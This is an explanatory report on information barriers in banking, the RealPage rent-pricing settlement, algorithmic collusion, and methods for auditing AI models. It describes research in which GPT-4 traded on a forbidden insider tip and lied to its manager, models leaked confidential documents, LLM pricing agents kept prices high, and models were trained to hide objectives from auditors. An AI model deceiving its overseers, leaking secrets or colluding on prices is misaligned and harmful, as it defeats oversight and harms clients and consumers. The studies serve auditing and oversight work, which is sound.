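The team combined two sets of confidential records from 2012 to 2017, the German central bank's register of loans and the market regulator's record of every trade by banks with a German licence. The study covers 47 banks, 618 listed companies and about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events such as profit warnings and mergers. It counts a bank as a company's main lender if it is the largest lender or provides at least 25% of the company's loans, so a company can have more than one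 main lender.

For each event, the researchers subtracted the number of shares a bank sold in the previous two weeks from the number it bought. They compared each main lender's trading with other banks' trading before the same event, and with the lender's own trading in other companies in the same industry. The table shows how much more main lenders bought, net of sales, before good news than before bad news after these comparisons, in shares per million that the company had issued.

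| Type of event | Change in share price | Extra shares per million |
|---|---|---|
| All events | Any | 3 |
| Unscheduled earnings and dividend news | Any | 20 |
| Unscheduled earnings and dividend news | Under 2% | 3 (not statistically significant) |
| Unscheduled earnings and dividend news | 2% to 6% | 34 |
| Unscheduled earnings and dividend news | 6% to 10% | 40 |
| Unscheduled earnings and dividend news | Over 10% | 3 (not statistically significant) |

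These amounts are small. The average company in the study was worth €2.2 billion, so 40 shares per million would be worth about €88,000. But the amounts are averages that include the many cases where a bank didn't trade. Main lenders also reversed most of their extra purchases within a month of good news.

A bank that traded at random would trade in the right direction before an event and reverse the trade afterwards about 25% of the time. Around unscheduled news that moved the price by more than 2%, banks that weren't main lenders did this 25.8% of the time. Being a main lender raised the probability by 6.2 percentage points.

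### Expertise or inside information?

Banks might trade well in their borrowers' shares because they specialise in those companies. The difference between scheduled and unscheduled news is evidence against this, because an expert should do better when an announcement is scheduled. Haselmann and colleagues ran three further tests.

The first test compared the same bank's trading in the same company at different times. The advantage was about 27 shares per million while the bank was the main lender and only 3 after the relationship ended. If the advantage came from expertise, it should have lasted longer. However, the test is weaker than it looks because the figure of 3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −22 to 28, so the advantage might have continued almost unchanged.

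The second test looked at new loans, because a bank collects fresh information from a company before lending it more money. In the quarter after a large new loan, the advantage was about 85 shares per million, compared with 24 at other times for the same banks and companies.

The third test is close to the case of the bank's agent. The team looked for events involving two companies, such as mergers, where a bank was the main lender to one and had no lending relationship with the other. Before these events, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely than other banks to make a well-timed trade in the second company's shares. This estimate comes from only 742 observations, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 35 points. Expertise in the second company could hardly explain the pattern, since the bank had no such advantage before that company's other news.

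Each main-lender relationship was associated with about €400,000 of extra trading profit per quarter. A stricter comparison within the same bank-company pair gave about €800,000, but that figure isn't statistically significant. The banks lost money on average when trading other companies' shares.

### A leak through risk management

Banking rules may create a route around the barrier. German and international rules require a bank to manage risk centrally, so its risk managers see both the loans and the trading positions. They mustn't tell the traders what the lending desk knows, but they set the traders' limits, so that knowledge could still affect trading.

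Suppose the trading desk has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending desk learns that good news is coming. A risk manager who sees both facts might order the traders to reduce the bet. The traders would then buy shares before the news, though nobody had told them why.

Haselmann and colleagues looked for this pattern using the banks' holdings 15 days before each unscheduled event that moved the price by more than 2%. Before good news, main lenders that had bet against the company bought an extra 81 shares per million, compared with 16 for those that owned shares and 4 for those with no position. Before bad news, main lenders that owned shares sold an extra 25 per million, and the others showed no significant change.

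Changes in limits would produce this pattern, but a tip from the lending desk might too, since a trader who had one would have good reason to close a losing position first. The team had no data on limits or on conversations inside the banks, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Some of the trading looks deliberate. Main lenders tended to split their well-timed trades into many small ones, and the same bank did this more when it was a company's main lender than when it wasn't. Splitting trades can also get a better price, but a change in limits wouldn't explain this difference. The main lenders' advantage also disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that the German regulator disclosed in those years involved moves of that size.

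Other traders seem to have noticed. In private deals, where each side knows who the other is, main lenders got worse prices for their borrowers' shares than they did on exchanges, by more than a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

The study gives a regulator good reason not to accept the existence of a barrier as proof that it worked. It doesn't prove that any particular trade was illegal, and it can't show how much the barriers helped, because all the banks had to have them and so there was no comparison group. The study also means that the input log for the bank's agent should include changes in risk limits, along with documents and messages.

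### Studies that found little leakage

*Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012), by contrast, used detailed broker records and found little evidence that investment banks' clients traded on information from the banks' takeover advice, share offerings and loans. According to Haselmann and colleagues, the study also found little connected trading when advisory banks acted as market makers, standing ready to buy and sell shares for others.

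Several other studies did find signs of leakage, for example in mutual funds that traded the shares of companies borrowing from an affiliated bank. Griffin and colleagues questioned these results because most relied on quarterly snapshots of investors' holdings, not on individual trades. That criticism doesn't apply to the German study, which uses individual trades and the banks' loan records.

Both results could be right. Griffin and colleagues mainly examined whether secrets reached a bank's clients, while the German study examined whether they reached the bank's own traders. A bank might be more careful about tipping off outsiders than about what passes between its own departments. The German evidence is more relevant to the trading agent, which uses the bank's own money.

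### Virtu's shared passwords

A barrier can also fail because people share passwords. Virtu Americas, a US broker-dealer, executed orders for large institutions and also traded for itself. It told customers it kept the two businesses apart. SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the company and its affiliates could open a database of customers' completed trades, using two widely shared sets of generic usernames and passwords.

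The database identified the customers and their trades. If a large customer had been buying a company's shares all day, one of Virtu's own traders could have guessed that the customer would buy more the next day, and bought first. The SEC also alleged that Virtu had misled customers by saying that only employees who needed the information could see it.

The case ended in December 2025, when a court entered a judgment against Virtu Americas, which had consented to it without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and to be bound by an order not to violate section 15(g). The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company. The SEC had not needed to show that a trader misused the data.

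Shared passwords weaken the log as well as the barrier, because the log shows only the generic username and not who opened the database. The firm would then find it hard to prove that its traders had not looked at the data. A bank that gives several AI agents the same login has the same problem, so each agent needs its own credentials, with access only to what its job requires. The restrictions also have to cover copies of the data, since the SEC's complaint also mentioned a backup database.

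### GPT-4 and a forbidden tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, investigated whether a model would trade on inside information. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* describes their experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a financial firm. The model could look up shares, place trades and exchange messages with people at the firm.

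The researchers then put the agent under pressure. A manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results. The agent looked for promising low-risk and medium-risk trades and found none. Another employee predicted that the whole market would fall in the next quarter. Finally, an employee sent a tip about an event such as an unannounced merger and told the agent it was not allowed to trade on the tip.

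In some runs GPT-4 made the trade anyway. In its written reasoning, it usually acknowledged that the trade was wrong, then weighed the risks and justified going ahead. It could also mislead its manager about the reason for the trade, and repeat the lie when asked directly.

The experiment showed that a model could do this, but the researchers had designed the situation to encourage misconduct, and even then GPT-4's behaviour varied. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would make the same trade. Manabat knew of no real case in which an AI system's misbehaviour had led to insider trading.

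The agent had instructions not to use the tip, but the tip was already in its context, so the barrier depended on the agent's willingness to obey. Restricting access to the deal files would not have helped, because the tip came in a message.

A rule that let the agent receive messages only from approved people on the public side would have stopped the tip, unless the employee who sent it was one of them. The firm could also have labelled every message from staff who handle deals and refused any order the agent placed after reading one. Neither rule would have worked if an approved trader had heard about the merger informally and mentioned it in an ordinary message. A restricted list might still have blocked the agent's order if the control room knew about the merger. A bank therefore has good reason to use all three controls.

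Manabat points out that the researchers knew which trade to examine because they had planted the tip. A bank's compliance staff wouldn't know that a tip existed, and the experiment showed that they couldn't rely on the agent to tell them. With a complete input log, the staff could search for the company's name in everything the agent had read before the trade.

An agent on the private side can also leak information. Manabat describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants in fictional companies. When the models' goals conflicted with the company's, many sometimes passed confidential documents to a competitor. These scenarios were also contrived, but a barrier around the trading agent wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, so the merger desk's agent needs limits on where it can send information.

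### What lawyers advised in 2026

The SEC has no rule on AI and insider trading. According to Manabat, in 2025 it withdrew a broader proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. Michael and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, wrote in 2026 that they knew of no reported court case on insider trading by or through an AI model. They suggest asking whether people designed a system that could foreseeably let inside information influence its trades. Written instructions to the model are useful, but a firm may need other controls too.

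Much of the advice extends ordinary barriers to AI systems. A firm might divide its data by deal team, company or contract, encrypt restricted data separately, and require approval before a model can use sensitive information for research or trading. It should also consider who can use each model. If the merger desk's model can answer questions about a deal, traders must not be able to ask it about that deal.

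Michael and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents that put data from several deals into one shared knowledge base. A model could then retrieve one client's secrets while working for another, or infer connections that no single deal team knew about. Manabat doubts that a single company-wide model could keep secrets from some employees and still be practical to use. Both views support giving each side of the barrier its own document store and agents.

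The firm should also keep an inventory of its nonpublic data. For each source, Michael and colleagues recommend recording where the data came from, when it arrived, what the contract allows, which securities it affects, and which people and systems may use it. The arrival date matters because old information is less likely to be material. The firm should log the AI system's outputs in a form that compliance staff can review, and check whether its trade surveillance can detect trades connected with restricted information.

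They also recommend using explainable AI, meaning methods that help people understand a system's decisions, to show that restricted information did not influence a trade. But they acknowledge that this is less useful where it is illegal to trade while knowingly possessing the information, whether or not it influenced the trade.

The law requires a firm's policies to be reasonable, and courts look to common practice in the industry to decide whether they are. A bank doesn't have to prove perfect noninterference, and a single failure doesn't automatically make its policies unreasonable. But common practice for AI agents is still developing, so a bank can't be sure in advance which controls a regulator will expect.

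Employees can bypass these controls by using AI tools that the firm hasn't approved. Manabat cites a survey in which 38% of employees said they had shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's permission.

### Models trained on inside information

The law is unclear when the secret may be in the agent's weights, because neither Rule 10b5-1 nor Article 9 specifies how to treat that case. Suppose the bank fine-tuned its agent on a folder that contained the deal memo. Nobody on the trading desk has read the memo, and it wasn't in the agent's context on the day of the purchase. A regulator could argue that the fine-tuning gave the agent the secret just as surely as pasting the memo into a prompt would have. The bank could reply that a model doesn't necessarily remember a document it was trained on.

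The bank could avoid the argument by treating the model like a wall-crossed employee and keeping it away from trading until the bid is public. The bank would then need a provenance record that shows which deals were in the training data and when each became public.

A model trained on many old deals is a harder case because it may have learned how the bank's clients behave before they make a bid, even if every bid in its training data is now public. Under Article 7 of the EU regulation, inside information has to be precise enough for someone to draw a conclusion about its possible effect on a price. General patterns from old deals probably don't meet that test, but using them to trade might still break the bank's promises to its clients.

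### The mosaic theory

Analysts often combine public facts with small pieces of nonpublic information to value a company's shares. Under the mosaic theory, this is legal if no single piece is both material and nonpublic. AI agents can combine far more pieces than a human analyst, so they could make the theory much more important.

The theory allows some inferences that strict input control would prevent. If the agent worked out from satellite images and public filings that the rival was a likely target, that would be ordinary research. The bank only has to hide proxies for the bid that come from information it has no right to use for trading.

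"Project Heron" is harder to defend. The calendar entry and the list of code names might each seem immaterial, but together they reveal the bid. The mosaic theory may not protect the bank, because both documents came from its own confidential files. Michael and colleagues say that immaterial nonpublic information may be acceptable in a mosaic if no restriction on its use makes the trade improper. The bank's agreement with its client would very likely contain such a restriction. EU law may be stricter still, because one step in a long process, such as a meeting between the two companies, can count as inside information by itself.

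Courts have been reluctant to accept this defence. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that several well-known defendants, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, tried it and failed.

### Trading in related companies

An agent that knows about the bid could profit by buying shares in a third company in the same industry instead of the rival. Those shares might rise when investors start to wonder who will be taken over next. Lawyers call this shadow trading. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a 2024 case that Manabat cites, a federal court in California found insider trading although the defendant had not traded in his own company's shares.

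US regulators may or may not pursue this theory much further. Michael and colleagues note that the current SEC may be less interested in novel cases, but they see no clear sign that it has lost interest in whether firms have proper policies. They also warn that a confidentiality agreement may forbid a firm to profit from deal information at all, even by trading other companies' shares. The EU definition of inside information covers information that relates to a company "directly or indirectly", so similar arguments are possible there.

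Shadow trading is much harder to stop with a restricted list than with an information barrier. With a list, the control room would have to predict every company whose shares the bid might affect, and a capable agent might think of one the control room had missed. If the agent never learns of the bid, the bank doesn't need to make that prediction.

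## Rent-setting software: a court order on data

A US federal court has approved an order that regulates a commercial algorithm mainly through its data. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. In 2022 a ProPublica investigation showed that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could resemble a cartel. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in August 2024 and later added six large landlords to the case.

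The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and that RealPage used the data both to train its models and to recommend rents to competing landlords. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings on the same street. If neither knows how full the other is, each has a reason to keep rents down. But software with occupancy data from both can recommend that they both charge more when their buildings are nearly full. The statement also alleges that the software's design aligned competitors' prices, and that RealPage used its store of data to monopolise the market for such software.

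RealPage and the government filed a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage admitted nothing and paid no penalty. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 19 May 2026). The order lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

### What data the software may use

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has separate rules for training and for run time, when the software recommends a rent. At run time the software may use a landlord's own confidential data and public data, such as advertised rents. It may not use RealPage's confidential data from other landlords, with two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of records and its landlord has no comparable building, the software may use another landlord's data from a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use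 of surveys from before 30 September 2024 in which RealPage asked landlords about their properties.

The software may be trained on other owners' confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The second condition matters because a landlord who signed a two-year lease 18 months ago is still charging that rent. According to the Department of Justice, the most common lease lasts 12 months and only about 7% last longer. The order therefore treats every lease in a database copy as inactive once the copy is at least 16 months old. The two-year lease could then be used for training while still active, if it came from a copy made 17 months ago.

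| Rule | Leak it closes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No confidential data from other owners at run time | A competitor's vacancies directly change the recommended rent | Advertised rents, and anything the landlord enters about competitors |
| Training data at least 12 months old and not from active leases | The model learns what competitors charge now | Lasting patterns, such as how tenants react to an increase |
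| Other owners' rents may train only the model that predicts whether tenants will accept a renewal offer | The software calculates a market rent from confidential leases | What that one model learns from the rents |
| No geographic variable narrower than a state, or narrower than the country in new models | The model learns local conditions from a few competing buildings | Local patterns that other variables reveal |
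| No shared substitute data for competing buildings | Two new buildings get similar recommendations because they borrowed the same records | Similar recommendations based on the same public data |
| No new surveys, and no sharing of confidential data by RealPage's pricing advisers | Staff pass on what the software may not | Landlords' own conversations |

The rule on substitute data also covers demand curves that RealPage invents without using any confidential data. If two competing buildings used the same invented curve, their rents could move together even if a barrier kept each building's data from the other.

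The government allowed state-level variables in RealPage's three existing models because states tend to be larger than the local rental markets in its complaint. One exception is the District of Columbia, which the order counts as a state even though it's only part of a metropolitan area. Variables that aren't geographic could also act as proxies for location, as the lending studies found for race.

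The order restricts how RealPage uses confidential data, but RealPage may still collect it for permitted uses. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) notes that the company updates its customers' data every night. Competitors' current leases will therefore still be in RealPage's systems, and RealPage has to keep the software from accessing them, much as a bank keeps its traders from seeing its deal files.

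### How the government checks compliance

The government selects a monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays the costs. The monitor serves for three years, and the government may extend the term by up to 18 months. RealPage must give the monitor full access to its staff and records. The monitor can inspect the code, obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models and how those models set prices, and check whether the software uses confidential data. The government may also inspect the code and interview employees itself.

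RealPage must also appoint a compliance officer, who audits the software's features and checks that borrowed data has been deleted once a building has two years of its own records. Every year the company's general counsel must certify, under penalty of perjury, that RealPage has followed the rules on data and features. The compliance officer must certify only that the company took "reasonable steps" to follow the age limit on training data.

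The order gave RealPage 180 days to retrain any model whose training data broke the rules. Reading the code can show which databases the software uses at run time, but not which data trained a model. The monitor could check the training data by having RealPage repeat the training and comparing the two models. RealPage's models are probably much smaller than a large language model. The order mentions random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees. If RealPage kept the data and the random settings, repeating the training could take little computing power and give exactly the same model. The order's monitoring rules don't require this test. They also don't require an input log for each recommendation, so a monitor who asked why one apartment's rent rose on a certain day would depend on whatever records RealPage had kept.

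Tenants will probably not see the monitor's reports, because the government and the monitor are allowed to publish them only in legal proceedings or where the law requires it.

### Limits on the software's features

The order sets rules on data, and it also changes software features that the government alleged pushed rents up whatever the inputs.

One feature calculated a price range from competitors' rents. The software could recommend a rent above the range but not below it. Suppose the range was $1,800 to $2,200. If the software may now recommend rents up to 5% above the top, or $2,310, it must also let the landlord allow rents down to 5% below the bottom, or $1,710. The landlord must set the limits on daily price changes, and they must be the same for increases and decreases.

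RealPage may not artificially reduce the number of apartments the software aims to lease, a change that would make a higher rent look optimal. When a type of apartment reaches its target occupancy, any increase the software recommends must be based only on that building's information. Landlords can still have the software accept recommendations automatically, but each must set its own limits. RealPage may not pay landlords to accept recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

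### High prices without shared secrets

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging any confidential data. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by simulating two companies with competing products. Each company used a simple learning algorithm to choose among 15 prices. The algorithm kept a table of how profitable each price had been, usually picked the best one, and sometimes tried another at random. The two algorithms couldn't communicate, and each received only its own profits and the prices both companies had charged in the previous round.

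In the main version, each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both companies would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%). Profits typically reached about 85% on this scale, so each company earned about 44% more than it would have under competition. Profits fell to 64% on the scale with three companies and 56% with four.

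The algorithms had also learned to punish price cuts, which is how a cartel can discourage cheating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

In a typical simulation, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to learn this, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. A company could train its algorithm in a simulated market first, but the algorithm might then do worse against real competitors.

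Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but further with the first. The difference came from the wording of the prompts, which an auditor who checked only for confidential data would have missed.

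Evidence from real markets is less direct. In a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, whose prices are public. Stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software raised their margins by an average of 9%, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The researchers had no list of users, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They could not rule out that competing stations shared a software supplier.

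It may not help to search the code for punishments either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can approach the monopoly level without punishments or threats. One seller uses a standard kind of learning algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. The other looks for the most profitable prices to charge against that algorithm. Each seller is only trying to increase its own revenue.

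RealPage's order would allow software to use the kinds of data in these experiments, because advertised rents are public and a landlord's profits are its own data. The data rules may still make this kind of collusion harder. The simulated companies always saw what their competitors had charged, but a real landlord can privately offer a new tenant a free month without changing the advertised rent. Competitors' software can't respond to that discount unless it has confidential lease data. The studies also don't show how often such collusion would occur in a rental market, where apartments differ and there may be many landlords.

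### Objections and the government's reply

The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that supports antitrust enforcement, filed its objections in February 2026. It pointed out that the run-time ban doesn't cover data that landlords enter about their competitors. If a few landlords own most of the apartments in a city, one of them could phone the others, ask about their plans and type in the answers. The institute acknowledged that exchanging such information may itself be illegal, but doubted that the government could police every local market. It also said, incorrectly, that RealPage could train its models on this data. The order forbids that, and RealPage also may not pass one landlord's entries to another.

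A second objection was that the order's wording is ambiguous. It bans the use of confidential data from properties that don't share an owner with a "Subject Property", defined as one for which the software recommends prices. If the term means only the building being priced, RealPage can't use any other owner's confidential data. If it means every building that uses the software, RealPage could still pool all its customers' data and would have to exclude only data from other properties. The institute thought the first reading more likely, but expected RealPage to prefer whichever reading suited it.

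The government's explanation supports the narrow reading, because it states that recommendations will be based only on public data and the owner's confidential data. RealPage also agreed that a court may enforce a reasonably specific provision in light of the order's purpose, even if the provision's wording is unclear. The pooled reading would therefore be hard to defend in court.

The institute's strongest objection is that RealPage could help landlords raise rents together even without confidential data. For example, it could recommend an arbitrary 20% increase to every customer in a city. Each landlord would know that competitors had probably received similar advice, and so could safely raise rents by 10%. The order lets landlords reject the advice but doesn't limit how large an increase RealPage can recommend. The institute asked the government to track rents in the affected cities and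 to change the order if they stayed above competitive levels. The order allows the government to reopen the case within five years if it decides that the terms haven't fully fixed the problem.

When the deal was announced, Common Dreams reported a similar criticism from Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the settlement a "sham" and argued that companies can also fix prices using public data. RealPage said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned.

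In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the Department of Justice addressed eight comments and continued to support the settlement. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem of landlords using the software to inflate rents.

RealPage's order may become a standard for other suppliers. In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords it had sued. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge from using outside software trained on other owners' confidential data, however old, unless the software meets the terms of RealPage's order, which allow old data. A supplier other than RealPage would have to certify that its product either was not trained on such data or meets those terms.

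The federal order doesn't settle the states' claims. Ten states had joined the lawsuit but not the settlement, according to Fortune (2025), which also reported that California and New York had passed laws against rent-setting software. RealPage argued that the federal deal had made the states' claims moot, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject that argument. In November, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported that a federal court had approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in a separate class action by renters.

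## Input control and interpretability compared

The pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high would have passed any audit of their inputs, because they received nothing confidential. The merger bank's regulator also has questions about the trading agent that can't be answered from input records, and each question calls for a different method.

| Question | Best method at present | Confidence | Main cost |
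|---|---|---|---|
| Could the agent have known about the bid? | Barriers, input logs and provenance records | High, if the list of channels is complete | The bank has to build the controls before the trade |
| Did the bid affect the purchase? | Counterfactual replay, with some help from the model's internals | Moderate, and only as a probability | Hundreds of reruns on the same version of the model |
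| What is the agent aiming at? | A search of the training data, then prompting and internals | Low | Days or weeks of expert work |
| What will it do in new situations? | Tests on real cases | Good for situations like past ones, poor for rare or hostile ones | New tests after every update |

### The argument over looking inside

Casper and colleagues begin their case for internal access with the limits of querying a model. An auditor has to guess which inputs to test, may miss rare failures, and can't distinguish the model's own behavior from the effect of a filter that blocks its worst outputs. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers without correcting the underlying flaw. Models often give inaccurate explanations of how they reached their decisions, and a failed test gives engineers little idea of what to repair.

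With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most alter the output, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues think these methods find more problems even in a system the public will only be able to query.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get to check how the system treated real people, so she doesn't rely on invented inputs. She agrees that black-box audits can't find which component failed or how to fix it, but says an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find them. She doesn't care how the system reasons if it consistently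 passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

O'Neil's approach suits many legal questions, such as whether a lender charges similar borrowers different prices. It can't cover a system nobody has used yet, or a kind of input that has never come up. It also needs the company's records of real decisions, which an auditor with only query access would lack. Her disagreement with Casper and colleagues is therefore partly about what "black-box" means.

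Economic theory gives another reason to look beyond outcomes. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, consider a regulator who can see only a simplified description of a lender's model. If many borrowers default, the lender may have built its model to underestimate risk, or it may have been honest and run into a recession. If the regulator punishes every bad outcome, honest lenders will turn away all risky applicants to protect themselves. The regulator does better by asking about the part of the model that a dishonest lender would have most reason to distort. A general explanation is usually less useful because it describes the average prediction and may leave out the distorted part. This approach works only if the regulator knows what kind of distortion to suspect, as the lender's regulator does here.

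Auditors can sometimes detect a bias that a developer built into a model just by querying it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking models from different companies the same questions, on politics for example, and measuring how far each model's answers differ from the rest. The method doesn't require an agreed right answer, but it would miss a bias that all the models shared.

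### How much access, data and computing power

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what each of these three resources adds to an audit. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This supports O'Neil, since an auditor can measure a gap in outputs from the outputs themselves.

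In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however much data it had, and each increase in access to the model's internals tended to improve its results. The models in both tasks were small, with only five input variables, so the figures are a poor guide to audits of language models.

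The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A language model computes its output in a series of layers, and nearly all the benefit of seeing internal layers came from the last one before the output. With that layer and 100 transcripts, probes had an average AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98.

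These probes were trained on one kind of lie, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on new lies of that kind but averaged 0.67 on other kinds, such as pretending not to know the answer to a dangerous question. On one of those other kinds, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. An auditor who used such a probe to check the trading agent's account of its purchase would therefore need evidence that the probe works on lies about trades.

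Outside investigators often get little access of any sort. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, which three researchers carried out in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report.

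### Whether a model used what it received

An input log can't show which inputs a model ignored. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how a rigged tool gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the number 492. The model had worked out the correct answer, 491, and reported it without mentioning the discrepancy. An auditor with only the log would know that 492 had reached the model, but not why the model had rejected it.

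*Pando* (2026) tests whether internal methods can identify which inputs affect a model's decisions. It uses 720 models, each fine-tuned to follow a randomly chosen decision tree, which is a sequence of up to four checks on ten labelled fields like those on a form. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. Most internal methods failed even with full access.

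The regulator can't assume the agent's explanation is true. Replay is the better test here because it doesn't depend on an honest answer or a correct reading of the model's internals.

### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison can't show whether internal access or the data mattered.

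A later experiment withheld the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and had dozens of other odd habits. The habits all came from a single hidden motive to please the reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

Anthropic gave AI investigators a tool made of two language models. One describes in ordinary words the audited model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The other tries to rebuild those numbers from the description. Investigators with this tool found the motive in 12% of runs, according to The Decoder. Investigators that could only talk to the model, or that used an older method of sorting activations into recognisable features, almost never found it.

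The new tool is a clear improvement, but the blogger Philipp Dubach (2026) says in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that someone with the training data could find the same motive in seconds with a keyword search. If he is right, the data may well have been more useful than the weights in the original game. Such a search is much easier, though, for someone who already knows the answer and so knows which words to look for.

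Examining a model's internals can also help an auditor decide where to look in the data. In another case that The Decoder describes, the tool's output suggested that Opus 4.6 had taken the writer of an English prompt for a native Russian speaker. Anthropic's researchers guessed that some training examples paired English prompts with replies in other languages, and a later check confirmed this.

### Experiments with more models

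Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for testing audit methods. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two copies learned from documents describing the behaviour and two from sample conversations. The researchers then trained one of each pair mildly not to admit the behaviour, and the other more strongly. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

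| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and automated prompts that have the model continue a piece of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and automated prompts that have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and automated openings that the model's replies must begin with | 51.6% |
| Chat, and changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

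The three best tools need no access to internals. Tools that do need it raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the mild secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, these tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. The change meant to make models honest did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

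Some of the best tools seem to work by getting a model to reproduce its training data. Having the model continue a text worked best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator had it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there, and the investigator soon worked out that the model favored them. Someone with access to the training data could have read about such users directly.

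The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Such results were partly due to the investigator, which never used a simpler text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable investigator might do better. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

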